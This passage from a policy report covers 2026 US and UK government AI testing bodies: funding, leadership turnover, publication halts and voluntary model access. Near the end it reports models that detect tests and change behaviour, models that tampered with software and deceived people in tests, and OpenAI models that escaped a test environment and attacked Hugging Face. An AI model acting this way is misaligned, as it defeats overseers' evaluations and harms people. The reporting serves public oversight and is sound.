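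The comparison also leaves out the rest of NIST's AI work, which received about $45 million in 2026. Including it would reduce the ratio from 8:1 to roughly 3:2. But that money funds standards and measurement science in general, and the centre is the part of NIST that tests frontier models, so 8:1 better reflects testing capacity.

The British institute has no founding law either, so the lack of one can't explain why the American centre is so much smaller. British ministers chose to spend more, and a later minister could reverse that choice about as easily as an American official could reverse a similar one.

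### The committee vote of 25 June 2026

Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would write the centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

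That was twice the centre's allocation, but $7 million less than the administration had requested for 2027 alone. Few people defended the figure. Obernolte called it "insufficient" for the work his own bill assigned, and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed and that this would be clearer when the bill was ready for the House floor. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, again saying that the right number was not yet clear.

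The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that he too fully supported an increase and that the centre should perhaps get more than the amendments proposed. But he wanted to authorise it "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". He presumably feared a larger sum would cost the bill votes or floor time, though he named no opponent. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, later said she would have voted for the $100 million.

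Babin's worry about the floor vote is a more convincing explanation for the $20 million figure than uncertainty about the right amount. A higher figure makes a bill look more expensive, and some members might vote against it for that reason alone. Uncertainty is a weak reason to settle on $20 million, since nobody had shown that this amount was right either. An authorisation that turned out too high would have done little harm, because appropriators could still have provided less.

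The committee gave the centre more work by accepting amendments on standards for AI agents, on research into how models reach their outputs, and on assessing trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves. It left the funding at $20 million, although Obernolte had argued that the centre would have too many responsibilities for that amount.

### Why a bill with no opponents stalled

H.R. 9363 had apparently not reached a vote of the full House by December. Attention had moved to a much larger bill that Obernolte was drafting with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft from June, would also give the centre a founding law. FedScoop reported that it would authorise $100 million a year, but only for fiscal 2027 to 2029, and would override some state AI laws.

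On 24 November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* that Obernolte still hoped to pass the larger bill before a new Congress took office on 3 January 2027. The newspaper presented this as a Republican attempt to lock in light regulation before Democrats took over. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats had won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the centre's supporters would have to start again unless both chambers passed the bill within about a month.

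In 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill to put the institute into law. Four senators, two from each party, introduced a new version on 26 February 2026. The new bill would also give the government more freedom to hire technical experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Committees in both chambers had backed a founding law within about two years, but the centre still didn't have one.

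The House committee's vote was unanimous and its leaders from both parties wanted a bigger budget for the centre, so open hostility doesn't explain the lack of a founding law. Congress has little floor time, and many popular bills expire before they get any. Bundling may also have hurt, because the Obernolte–Trahan draft ties a founding law that almost everyone accepts to a contested plan on state laws. Anyone who opposes the plan has a reason to hold up the whole bill. The sponsors could reply that a small bill about one office would never get floor time by itself, and the record of the smaller bills partly supports this.

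### Why companies ask Congress to fund their tester

The most detailed public request for money came on 21 April 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other signatories wrote to the leaders of the House committee that drafts funding bills. The signatories asked for more money for NIST and the centre but named no sum. They included advocacy groups that worry about catastrophic risks from AI, two universities, the trade body Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), and a few companies such as Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances.

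None of the largest AI developers signed under its own name. The Associated Press reported that by August OpenAI had separately asked policymakers for more money and support for the centre.

There is no sign that the letter or OpenAI's appeal changed a budget. The letter went to Congress, but the proposed increase to $27 million came from the administration, which decides its budget requests within the Commerce Department and the White House. The committee's bill was still at $20 million two months after the letter. OpenAI's appeal was public by August, but its exact date is unclear, and no later decision on the centre's funding matches it.

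Companies may simply want a competent tester. An understaffed office takes longer to examine a model and is more likely to misjudge it, and both can cost a developer money. Officials with security clearances can also test for dangers, such as help with biological weapons, that a company may struggle to assess alone. A firm like Workday, which builds products on AI, has a simpler interest in reliable public standards for the technology it uses. The April letter makes this kind of case, saying that better measurement would build public trust and support American innovation. It doesn't mention state laws.

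The other explanation is that companies prefer a friendly federal body to state regulators. Under both the House bill and the Obernolte–Trahan draft, the centre would write voluntary guidelines, so developers can support its funding without taking on new obligations. A well-funded federal tester also makes it easier to argue that states don't need to regulate AI themselves. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the draft, defended it by warning against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws".

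These motives would lead to different behaviour if Congress considered funding the centre in a bill that left state laws alone. A company that mainly wants a good tester should still support the funding, while one that mainly wants relief from state laws should lose interest. SIIA's behaviour fits the first motive fairly well. It signed the April letter and, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*, backed the Senate bill. Neither the letter nor published summaries of the bill include a plan to override state laws.

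OpenAI's motive is harder to judge, because the reported appeal doesn't show whether its support depended on limits to state law. A developer could want capable federal testers for their own sake and also expect them to help its case against state rules. But a company that wanted only a weak tester had no need to ask for anything, since the existing one had just $10 million a year and very few staff.

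## How leadership changes and new reporting lines affected the US centre in 2026

While Congress discussed giving the US centre more money, the White House took closer control of it. The centre lost two directors between April and July 2026, and in early November it still had only an acting head. In June, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. By autumn, some of its senior staff were reportedly answering to the White House as well as to the Commerce Department. Much of this account comes from unnamed officials, and some of the centre's own publications complicate it.

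### Two departures in three months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April. The White House removed him after four days, according to Transformer's July analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* summarises a Washington Post account that the White House acted once it realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the administration. In February, the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

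The order of events supports this explanation, but the evidence for the motive is second-hand. There may also have been a legitimate concern about a conflict of interest, since Burns would have overseen tests of his former employer's models, but governments can usually manage such conflicts by keeping the person out of the relevant decisions. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, also came from the industry and had led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. So the objection was probably to Anthropic in particular. That could make recruitment harder, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned at a handful of companies, any of which might fall out with a president.

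Chris Fall, who took over later in April, was a safer choice. A neuroscientist by training, he had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. When the government restricted access to Anthropic's two most advanced models in June, Politico reported that Fall was behind talks with the company's executives about restoring it. He therefore had a part in one of the year's biggest AI decisions, but Transformer judged that the centre's own tests had little influence on the outcome.

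The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July, after three months in the job. NDTV noted that the administration had not disclosed why he left. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, later wrote in a letter that public reporting showed the White House had "abruptly ousted" both directors, but the same letter also said that Fall had resigned. News accounts of Fall's exit don't mention any pressure. He may have been frustrated by the centre's loss of influence or wanted to do something else. His departure is therefore poor evidence of political interference, unlike Burns's.

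Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting head of the centre. The Commerce Department said a permanent director could follow within weeks, but the post was still vacant on 8 November, according to the Associated Press. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, which limits the time he can give the centre. An acting head may find it harder to resist instructions from the White House than a permanent one would.

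Some observers saw another sign of the centre's decline in July, when the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate how federal agencies report security vulnerabilities. The White House named the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security as participants, but not the centre. This is weak evidence by itself, because the centre is part of the Commerce Department and its official tasks don't include running a reporting system for software flaws. A June White House memo on national security is stronger evidence, because its section on AI threats mentioned security officials but not the centre, even though assessing such threats is one of the centre's main jobs.

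### The halt in publication

The centre used to publish a wide range of work. NIST's list of its releases includes two pre-release model tests run with the British institute, draft guidance for developers, research on AI agent hijacking, and advice on the statistics of model evaluations. The list also includes the reports on Chinese models that followed the 2025 renaming.

The first sign of tighter control came in May 2026, when the announcement of the centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from its website. The Commerce Department gave no explanation. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, attributed the removal to White House officials, who were still completing an executive order on testing new models. Trump signed the order on 2 June.

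The same article, the main source for the halt, reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. It attributed this to "people familiar with the matter". A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but her quoted remarks did not deny the instruction. The centre continued to test models internally.

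Security was a reasonable argument for holding back some results. Anthropic's Mythos and other new models could carry out cyberattacks, and a detailed report on which attacks worked might help someone repeat them. But some officials told the Journal that they saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over model evaluation. They were also annoyed that the executive order seemed to give a new group work that the centre was already doing. An official may have both motives, sincerely worrying about security and also wanting to be in charge of it.

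The halt was either partial or temporary. NIST released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, about five weeks after the Journal's report. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, and NIST updated it on 12 August. The centre also issued guidance on AI agents in October and a draft on testing methods in November. The Associated Press therefore overstated the halt when it wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". However, the centre does seem to have stopped releasing new model assessments after Kimi K3. On 24 November, its home page still featured the assessment from 17 July.

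Both July reports were about Chinese open-weight models. Officials may have exempted these from the halt, since attackers can download such models anyway and the administration likes to publicise their weaknesses. Alternatively, officials may have lifted the halt for a few weeks, or the Journal's sources may have overstated its scope. If Chinese models were exempt, the halt would not have affected most of the centre's usual model reports.

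The Kimi K3 assessment also weakens the security argument for a blanket halt. One test simulated an attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed them in six and seven. The centre published these scores but described the attack only in outline, so the public learned how well the models could carry it out without learning how to do it themselves. The centre could presumably do the same for an American model.

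### What members of Congress asked

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, raised the matter publicly in June, before the August date that the Associated Press gave for the questions from Congress. He wrote to Cairncross and to Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 30 June. In the letter, reprinted in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Budd supported the administration's security aims and praised the expertise of the National Security Agency (NSA). But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible".

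The centre published the GLM-5.2 report 17 days later. Budd's appeal may have worked, since the timing fits and he had chosen an argument that the White House was likely to accept. But the centre may have been about to publish the report anyway, and nobody involved has said that the letter prompted it.

Democrats wrote two letters in August, and the first was only partly about testing. In that letter, dated 3 August, five senators asked the administration to explain how it decided to restrict access to advanced models. They called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, and asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) lists six addressees, including Kratsios, Cairncross and three cabinet secretaries, but nobody from the centre.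 The administration had by then finished a voluntary framework for testing new models, but it still had not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the centre itself on 13 August and asked for answers by 1 September. He first asked for the specific justification for three reported actions: the removal of the directors, the deletion of the company agreements from the website, and the block on model assessments. He also asked how the department would handle dangerous Chinese models while the centre had no permanent head.

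Khanna's most specific complaint was about censorship. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the centre to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". The earlier reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking had covered propaganda or censorship, but Khanna cited press reports that the latest ones did not. There is an innocent explanation for Kimi K3. NIST presented that work as a preliminary study of cyber abilities, and the way the model was hosted limited the tests staff could run. That explanation doesn't apply to GLM-5.2. Without a reply from the department, outsiders can't tell whether the centre withheld censorship results or never ran the tests.

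Lutnick has not publicly answered Khanna. *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026) quotes a letter of 16 October in which Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that his department had not formally replied to any of her requests "in nearly two years". She set a new deadline of 6 November. Lofgren was writing about her own requests, but her complaint suggests that the department's silence about the centre may reflect a habit of not answering Democrats rather than something particular to hide.

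Members of the minority party can ask for documents but generally can't compel a department to produce them. The Democrats will gain that power in January 2027, when they take control of the House and its committees, which can issue subpoenas. If officials did block a finished report, a subpoena could reveal it.

### Who the centre answers to

Formally, the centre's director reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the commerce secretary. The centre's official task list still reflected this in late November, with Kratsios' office listed as one of several bodies the centre coordinates with.

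Two news reports described a different arrangement in practice. The Information, a technology news site, published the first on 12 October, and CNA carried a Reuters summary of it. The Associated Press published its own investigation on 8 November. The table lists their claims.

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| In about April 2026, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre jointly with him | A senior Commerce Department official, unnamed, in The Information |
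| The administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross | A White House official, unnamed, in The Information |
| Officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office | Two former government officials, unnamed, in the Associated Press |

The sources seem to be different people, and they agree that control was moving towards the White House, so some informal White House role is likely. The extent of the change is less clear, because the Associated Press did not name the office involved and neither report shows whether the three officials have moved. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre.

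If the claim about joint management is true and Cairncross had been helping to run the centre since April, he gave the June instruction to halt publication as one of its managers. But the source for the claim worked for Lutnick's department and had a reason to describe a loss of control as an invitation. The Journal's sources had described officials who were upset at Cairncross for exerting more influence.

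A White House official told The Information that the move was made because coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made its AI decisions. This is plausible, given how many offices were involved in AI policy by then, but an official would probably say the same if the main aim were control.

On 4 October, Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* named the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the head of the government's personnel office as its other leaders. They were to report to Trump and his chief of staff at the time, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter,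 2026) also listed Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

The Force is a matter of public record, unlike the changes to the centre's reporting lines. Its task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and to manage the government's dealings with companies, consumers, religious groups and others. The parts of Trump's announcement printed in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* don't mention testing models, and none of the named members comes from the Commerce Department. No published account places the centre under the Force. But if Clayton decides that testing falls within his task, four senior officials could each have a claim on the centre's work.

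### Whether closeness to the White House helps or harms

The best argument for closeness to the White House is that the centre's independence had not achieved much. Transformer reported that the centre seemed to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government took it offline. Yet the decision came out of a contest between people with access to the president, including Wiles, Bessent, the investor David Sacks and several business leaders. Staff who work beside Kratsios and Cairncross could at least show their results to the people who make such decisions. Supporters of the change also told the Associated Press that it might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

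The British institute shows that testers can be close to a head of government and still do useful work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Transformer found that the institute fed its work into regulation and worked with other agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. In documents published with their latest models, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities in those models and the American centre with none. However, Leung's two roles are public and let a tester advise a politician, whereas in the reported American arrangement testers take instructions from political appointees, one of whom has reportedly already told them to stop publishing.

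Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. An official could do this without falsifying any data, by delaying a report until a model was already in wide use, leaving out an awkward section, or deciding that a particular test was not a priority. The Burns affair suggests that the White House could also use the centre against a company it dislikes. Results on Anthropic's models might then reach the public sooner than results on a competitor's, and readers would have no way to know.

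Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, raised a different objection. He told the Associated Press that appointments such as Clayton's treat model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The article contrasted this approach with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the results with the public. Individual rights had already been removed from the US centre's task list in 2025, so the new reporting lines continue a trend.

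Nobody has publicly identified a finding that officials altered. The critics quoted by the Associated Press described a risk but gave no example. The evidence that officials withheld findings is stronger but incomplete. If the Journal's sources were right, the June instruction kept at least some assessments from the public for a time, but no one has named a finished report that it blocked. The lack of an example is only slightly reassuring, because the people who would know are current staff, and the former officials who spoke to the Associated Press asked for anonymity to protect those staff from repercussions.

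The visible lobbying by companies in this period mostly favoured the centre. OpenAI talked to administration officials about preserving the centre's power, and Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the centre was capable of sophisticated testing. OpenAI had its own interest in this, since it had worked with the centre since the Biden administration and had less reason to expect a quick and predictable review from the NSA. Sacks, whose background is in technology investment, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models. But a quarrel with one company and security officials' desire for more control explain the reported decisions to remove Burns and halt publication better than lobbying does.

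## How reliance on voluntary access gives companies leverage

The White House can replace the head of the US centre, but the centre still depends on developers to hand over unreleased models. The British institute has more money and staff but depends on companies in the same way. Most large developers have cooperated with both bodies most of the time. In September 2026, however, Anthropic did not provide the British institute with a powerful model.

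### What the agreements promise

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described each as a framework for giving the institute access to major new models and for joint work on safety. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the institute would get access both before and after public release, and that the agreements were not legally binding.

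Both companies had renegotiated their terms by May 2026, when the centre announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described these five companies as all the major American developers. The newer agreements allow tests in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part. NIST said one purpose of these agreements was "driving voluntary product improvements", so companies are not required to act on a bad result.

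NIST's announcements don't specify which models count as major, how many days testers get, or who decides what to publish. Companies have the most freedom to limit their cooperation on these points.

The British arrangements are even looser. Several developers promised the government early or priority access in 2023, and the AI Security Institute has since signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. But the institute still has no statutory power, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* noted in September 2026. In a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister told Parliament that the institute had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, which is a weaker claim than saying it had tested all their models.

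### What a company can hold back

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks. The institute needs to learn about the model and get access to it before then. But the developer can treat the model as a minor update that their voluntary access agreement doesn't cover, or offer it only to selected customers and exclude the institute.

Testers also need time, and the developer controls how much they get by setting the release date. Some tests take only hours. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express, described how the British institute's red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. An uplift study takes much longer because it needs human participants. A developer that hands over a model in the last week before release may therefore get a useful check of its safeguards,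 but probably won't get a good assessment of whether the model would help a real attacker. The length of the American testing window became a separate dispute in 2026.

Access to a version of a model with fewer safeguards saves testers time. When the ordinary version refuses a dangerous request, it may lack the knowledge to answer, or its safeguards may have blocked the answer. Testers who get only that version have to break its safeguards before they can measure what the model can do. NIST wrote that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they sometimes don't.

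Testers also benefit from technical information, such as how the developer trained the model and what its own tests found. This information has become more important because, as Rost points out, recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour. He argues that even full access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and training records would not solve this problem. Testers might therefore get a misleading result even if a company cooperated completely.

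Finally, the institute has to decide with the company what it can publish. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that by January 2026 the institute had published detailed evaluations of only two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had also evaluated 22 models without naming them. It recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours in 1.8 million attempts to make these models misbehave, and every model had weaknesses. A bank choosing between two of the models would learn that both had flaws but not which was safer. Companies may have insisted on anonymity, or the institute may have preferred it, since it has always held back commercially sensitive material.

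The same article reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had objected to differences between British and American test methods. The complaint is reasonable, because two tests of the same risk should be comparable, but it also gives a company an argument for discounting a result it dislikes.

### Late and refused access

In May 2024, months after the British institute launched, a House of Commons committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that the committee considered this a breach of the companies' agreement at the Bletchley summit and wanted the next government to name the developers that had refused access. The agreement carried no penalty, so public embarrassment was about the only sanction available.

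Access had improved by April 2026, when Anthropic announced its model Mythos. The company did not release Mythos to the public because the model could find and exploit security flaws. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and published its findings six days after the announcement.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it was the first of the company's models that the UK institute did not get to test before release. The article cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had given access to similar American organisations. Anthropic's only public explanation was that the model was restricted to American organisations.

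Pressure from Washington is the most likely explanation. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend Mythos 5 and its consumer model, Fable 5. *US allows limited re-release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Berker, 2026) reports that he later restored access to Mythos 5 for trusted users, expected to number around 100 organisations. That experience would give the company good reason to hesitate before sending the next version abroad.

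The Office of the National Cyber Director made the White House request to withhold new models from the British testers, according to a Politico report of 24 September summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, which makes it more reliable than if it rested on two unnamed sources alone. The US official quoted by Politico said the government had followed this policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

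But the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, at about the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. If the policy covered every new model, Washington may have finished its own review of Astra first, or OpenAI may have interpreted the policy less strictly than Anthropic. Mythos 5.1 was also more sensitive in one respect, because Anthropic had relaxed its safeguards for a group of approved users. Anthropic may have had some choice about withholding the model, but how much isn't publicly known.

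*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. That is a long time at the current pace of releases. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 only three weeks apart, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the same day as Opus 5.5. Unless the institute had already tested these last three models, it regained access in October too late to test them before release.

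An institute that doesn't get access to a model before release can still test the public product as any customer can. If the release is restricted, the institute may have to wait for competitors to catch up. Recent open-weight models were found to have cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier, so a government without access to a restricted model might wait about that long to examine something comparable. By then, attackers could download the comparable model too.

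Companies have less leverage over the US government as a whole than over its testers. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, described a shift of power in July from the developers to the administration. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in phases at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". The government is also a large customer, and Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that technology companies were proposing safety measures to keep their federal contracts. The US government's leverage does not help the British institute, which needs the goodwill of American companies and, since September, has also had reason to worry about the goodwill of the US government.

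### What access has produced

The best argument for voluntary access is that it lets testers find faults while companies can still fix them. Xander Davies, who leads the British institute's red team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science department's annual report, wrote that the institute had identified dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release evaluations. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents also credit the institute with finding several.

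It is harder to tell how much safer the models became. A count of vulnerabilities doesn't show how serious they were or how many the companies fixed. These accounts include no example of a company delaying or cancelling a model because of an institute's findings. The US government ordered or requested the clearest changes to releases in 2026, the suspension of Mythos 5 and the phased launch of GPT-5.6. There is therefore good evidence that voluntary testing leads companies to repair safeguards, but weak evidence that it affects whether they release a model.

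The institute has also published findings that embarrassed its partners. According to GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance*, it reported in August 2026 that models including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to tamper with real software during tests and had deceived real people while doing so. In related research, it examined what it calls cheating, where a model pursues something outside its task or breaks a rule it was given. The institute concluded that such behaviour could become more damaging and harder to detect as models improve, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

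These publications are evidence that testers will criticise companies even when they depend on them for access, though the testers may have softened their wording or left other reports unpublished. The American restrictions explain Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 better than retaliation does, although the decision came only weeks after the August findings. OpenAI's model appeared in the same findings, and OpenAI still gave the institute access to Astra.

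### Staff who move between companies and government

The British institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. There is no public count of how many came from the companies whose models the institute tests, and neither institute appears to publish how many leave for those companies. Most of the evidence on movement between the institutes and the companies therefore concerns a few prominent people.

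Collin Burns, whom the White House removed from the US centre after four days, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. To take the job, he had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity, which removed his most direct conflict of interest.

Some well-known people have moved from government to AI companies. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became a senior adviser to Anthropic. ACOBA, the committee that advises former ministers on new jobs, recognised in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that his government had introduced policies that people might see as beneficial to a company such as Anthropic. It also considered the risk that he could offer the company unfair access to government.

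Matt Clifford, an architect of Britain's AI strategy, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic while chairing ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research. The government reportedly let him keep both posts at first. He resigned from ARIA after a controversy, and the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) asked ministers what safeguards they had agreed and whether they would review the rules on such moves. Clifford's and Sunak's moves suggest close ties between the institute's political founders and one of the companies it examines, though neither man was testing models and there is no sign that either influenced a test.

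The case for letting people move between companies and institutes is mostly practical. Few people know how to test a frontier model, many of them learned at the companies, and governments pay less. Davies chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, but an institute can't rely on everyone doing the same. If it couldn't hire from companies, it would have fewer experts, and if its staff couldn't leave for companies, fewer people would join. But a tester who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on its model. Giving up equity doesn't reduce that risk. A waiting period before testers can join a company whose models they have tested might, though it would make recruiting somewhat harder.

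### Evaluators chosen by the companies

In September 2026 the leading companies began to promote another kind of outside check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers bring in embedded evaluators, specialists from outside organisations who work inside the company. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged to do the same at OpenAI. On 29 September six companies also signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

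Embedded evaluators could observe a model's development, which government testing mostly doesn't allow. An institute that receives a finished model a few weeks before release sees little of that process. The Hugging Face attack in July came from OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment, so testing the finished product before release would have been too late to prevent it. Someone working inside the company might have noticed the weakness in time. The US centre has too few staff to place people in every large developer, even if the companies agreed.

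However, the arrangement has the same weakness as the government agreements. The Associated Press pointed out that companies can limit evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. An evaluator that depends on a company for both payment and access has even more reason to accommodate it than a public institute does. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing would have if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems or hired outsiders.

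If the Financial Times was right, American organisations examined Mythos 5.1 when the British institute could not, so other evaluators took the place of a government tester. The reason may have been pressure from Washington rather than Anthropic preferring friendlier examiners. This is only one case and can't show a trend. OpenAI also asked for more support for the US centre, which suggests it didn't see private evaluation as a complete substitute.

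Private evaluators would add to public testing if they could publish without the company's permission, gave their results to the government, and could not be dismissed by the company for a bad report. Amodei moved some way towards this in November, when he proposed in a second essay that AI legislation include independent evaluators, testing and auditing, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A legal duty would make it harder for a company to end an inconvenient evaluation.

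Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggested that in such a system the British institute could help set the requirements for private testing firms, and Britain's accreditation body could certify the firms that met them. Other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, the institute's free testing software. This plan would make the institute less dependent on seeing every model first, but ministers would have to widen its mandate. The institute would also need to keep enough access of its own to know whether the private firms were doing good work.

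### Whether an adviser can also police

By October 2026, the debate had shifted to whether the British institute should keep its friendly relationship with companies at all. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose and said it was in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued that turning the UK's AI safety institute into a regulator would threaten its position as a trusted technical body. Companies now give its testers versions of their models without safeguards, and hear about faults in private, because they face no penalty for what the testers find. If the testers could fine them or block a release, the companies' lawyers would probably tell them to hand over only what the law required.

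The campaign group ControlAI takes the opposite view and has proposed making the institute an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards. September's events strengthen this case, because the trusted relationship did not protect the institute's access when the White House objected. But British legal powers might not have helped much either, because they would be difficult to enforce against an American company over a model it had not released in Britain, particularly if the US government had asked it not to share the model.

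In November the House of Commons business committee recommended that the institute supply technical evidence and a separate regulator enforce the rules, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. This would spare the institute from punishing the companies it advises, but it wouldn't fully restore their incentive to be candid, since they would know that anything they told the institute might reach the regulator. Informal technical help, which is difficult to require by law, would suffer most. Access and testing time are easier to write into a statute, so a legal right to them might be worth some loss of candour.

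An institute with more authority would also have to answer more readily to Parliament. In September, Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute had gone almost two months without confirming a meeting his committee had requested. That delay might be tolerable in a small research body, but much less so in one whose evidence could stop a company from releasing a product.

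The government has not chosen between the two roles. At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also said the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion. The institute would then be helping to write the standards while still evaluating companies' models by invitation, with no power to require access.

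## How companies lobby on AI rules and what studies show about the effect

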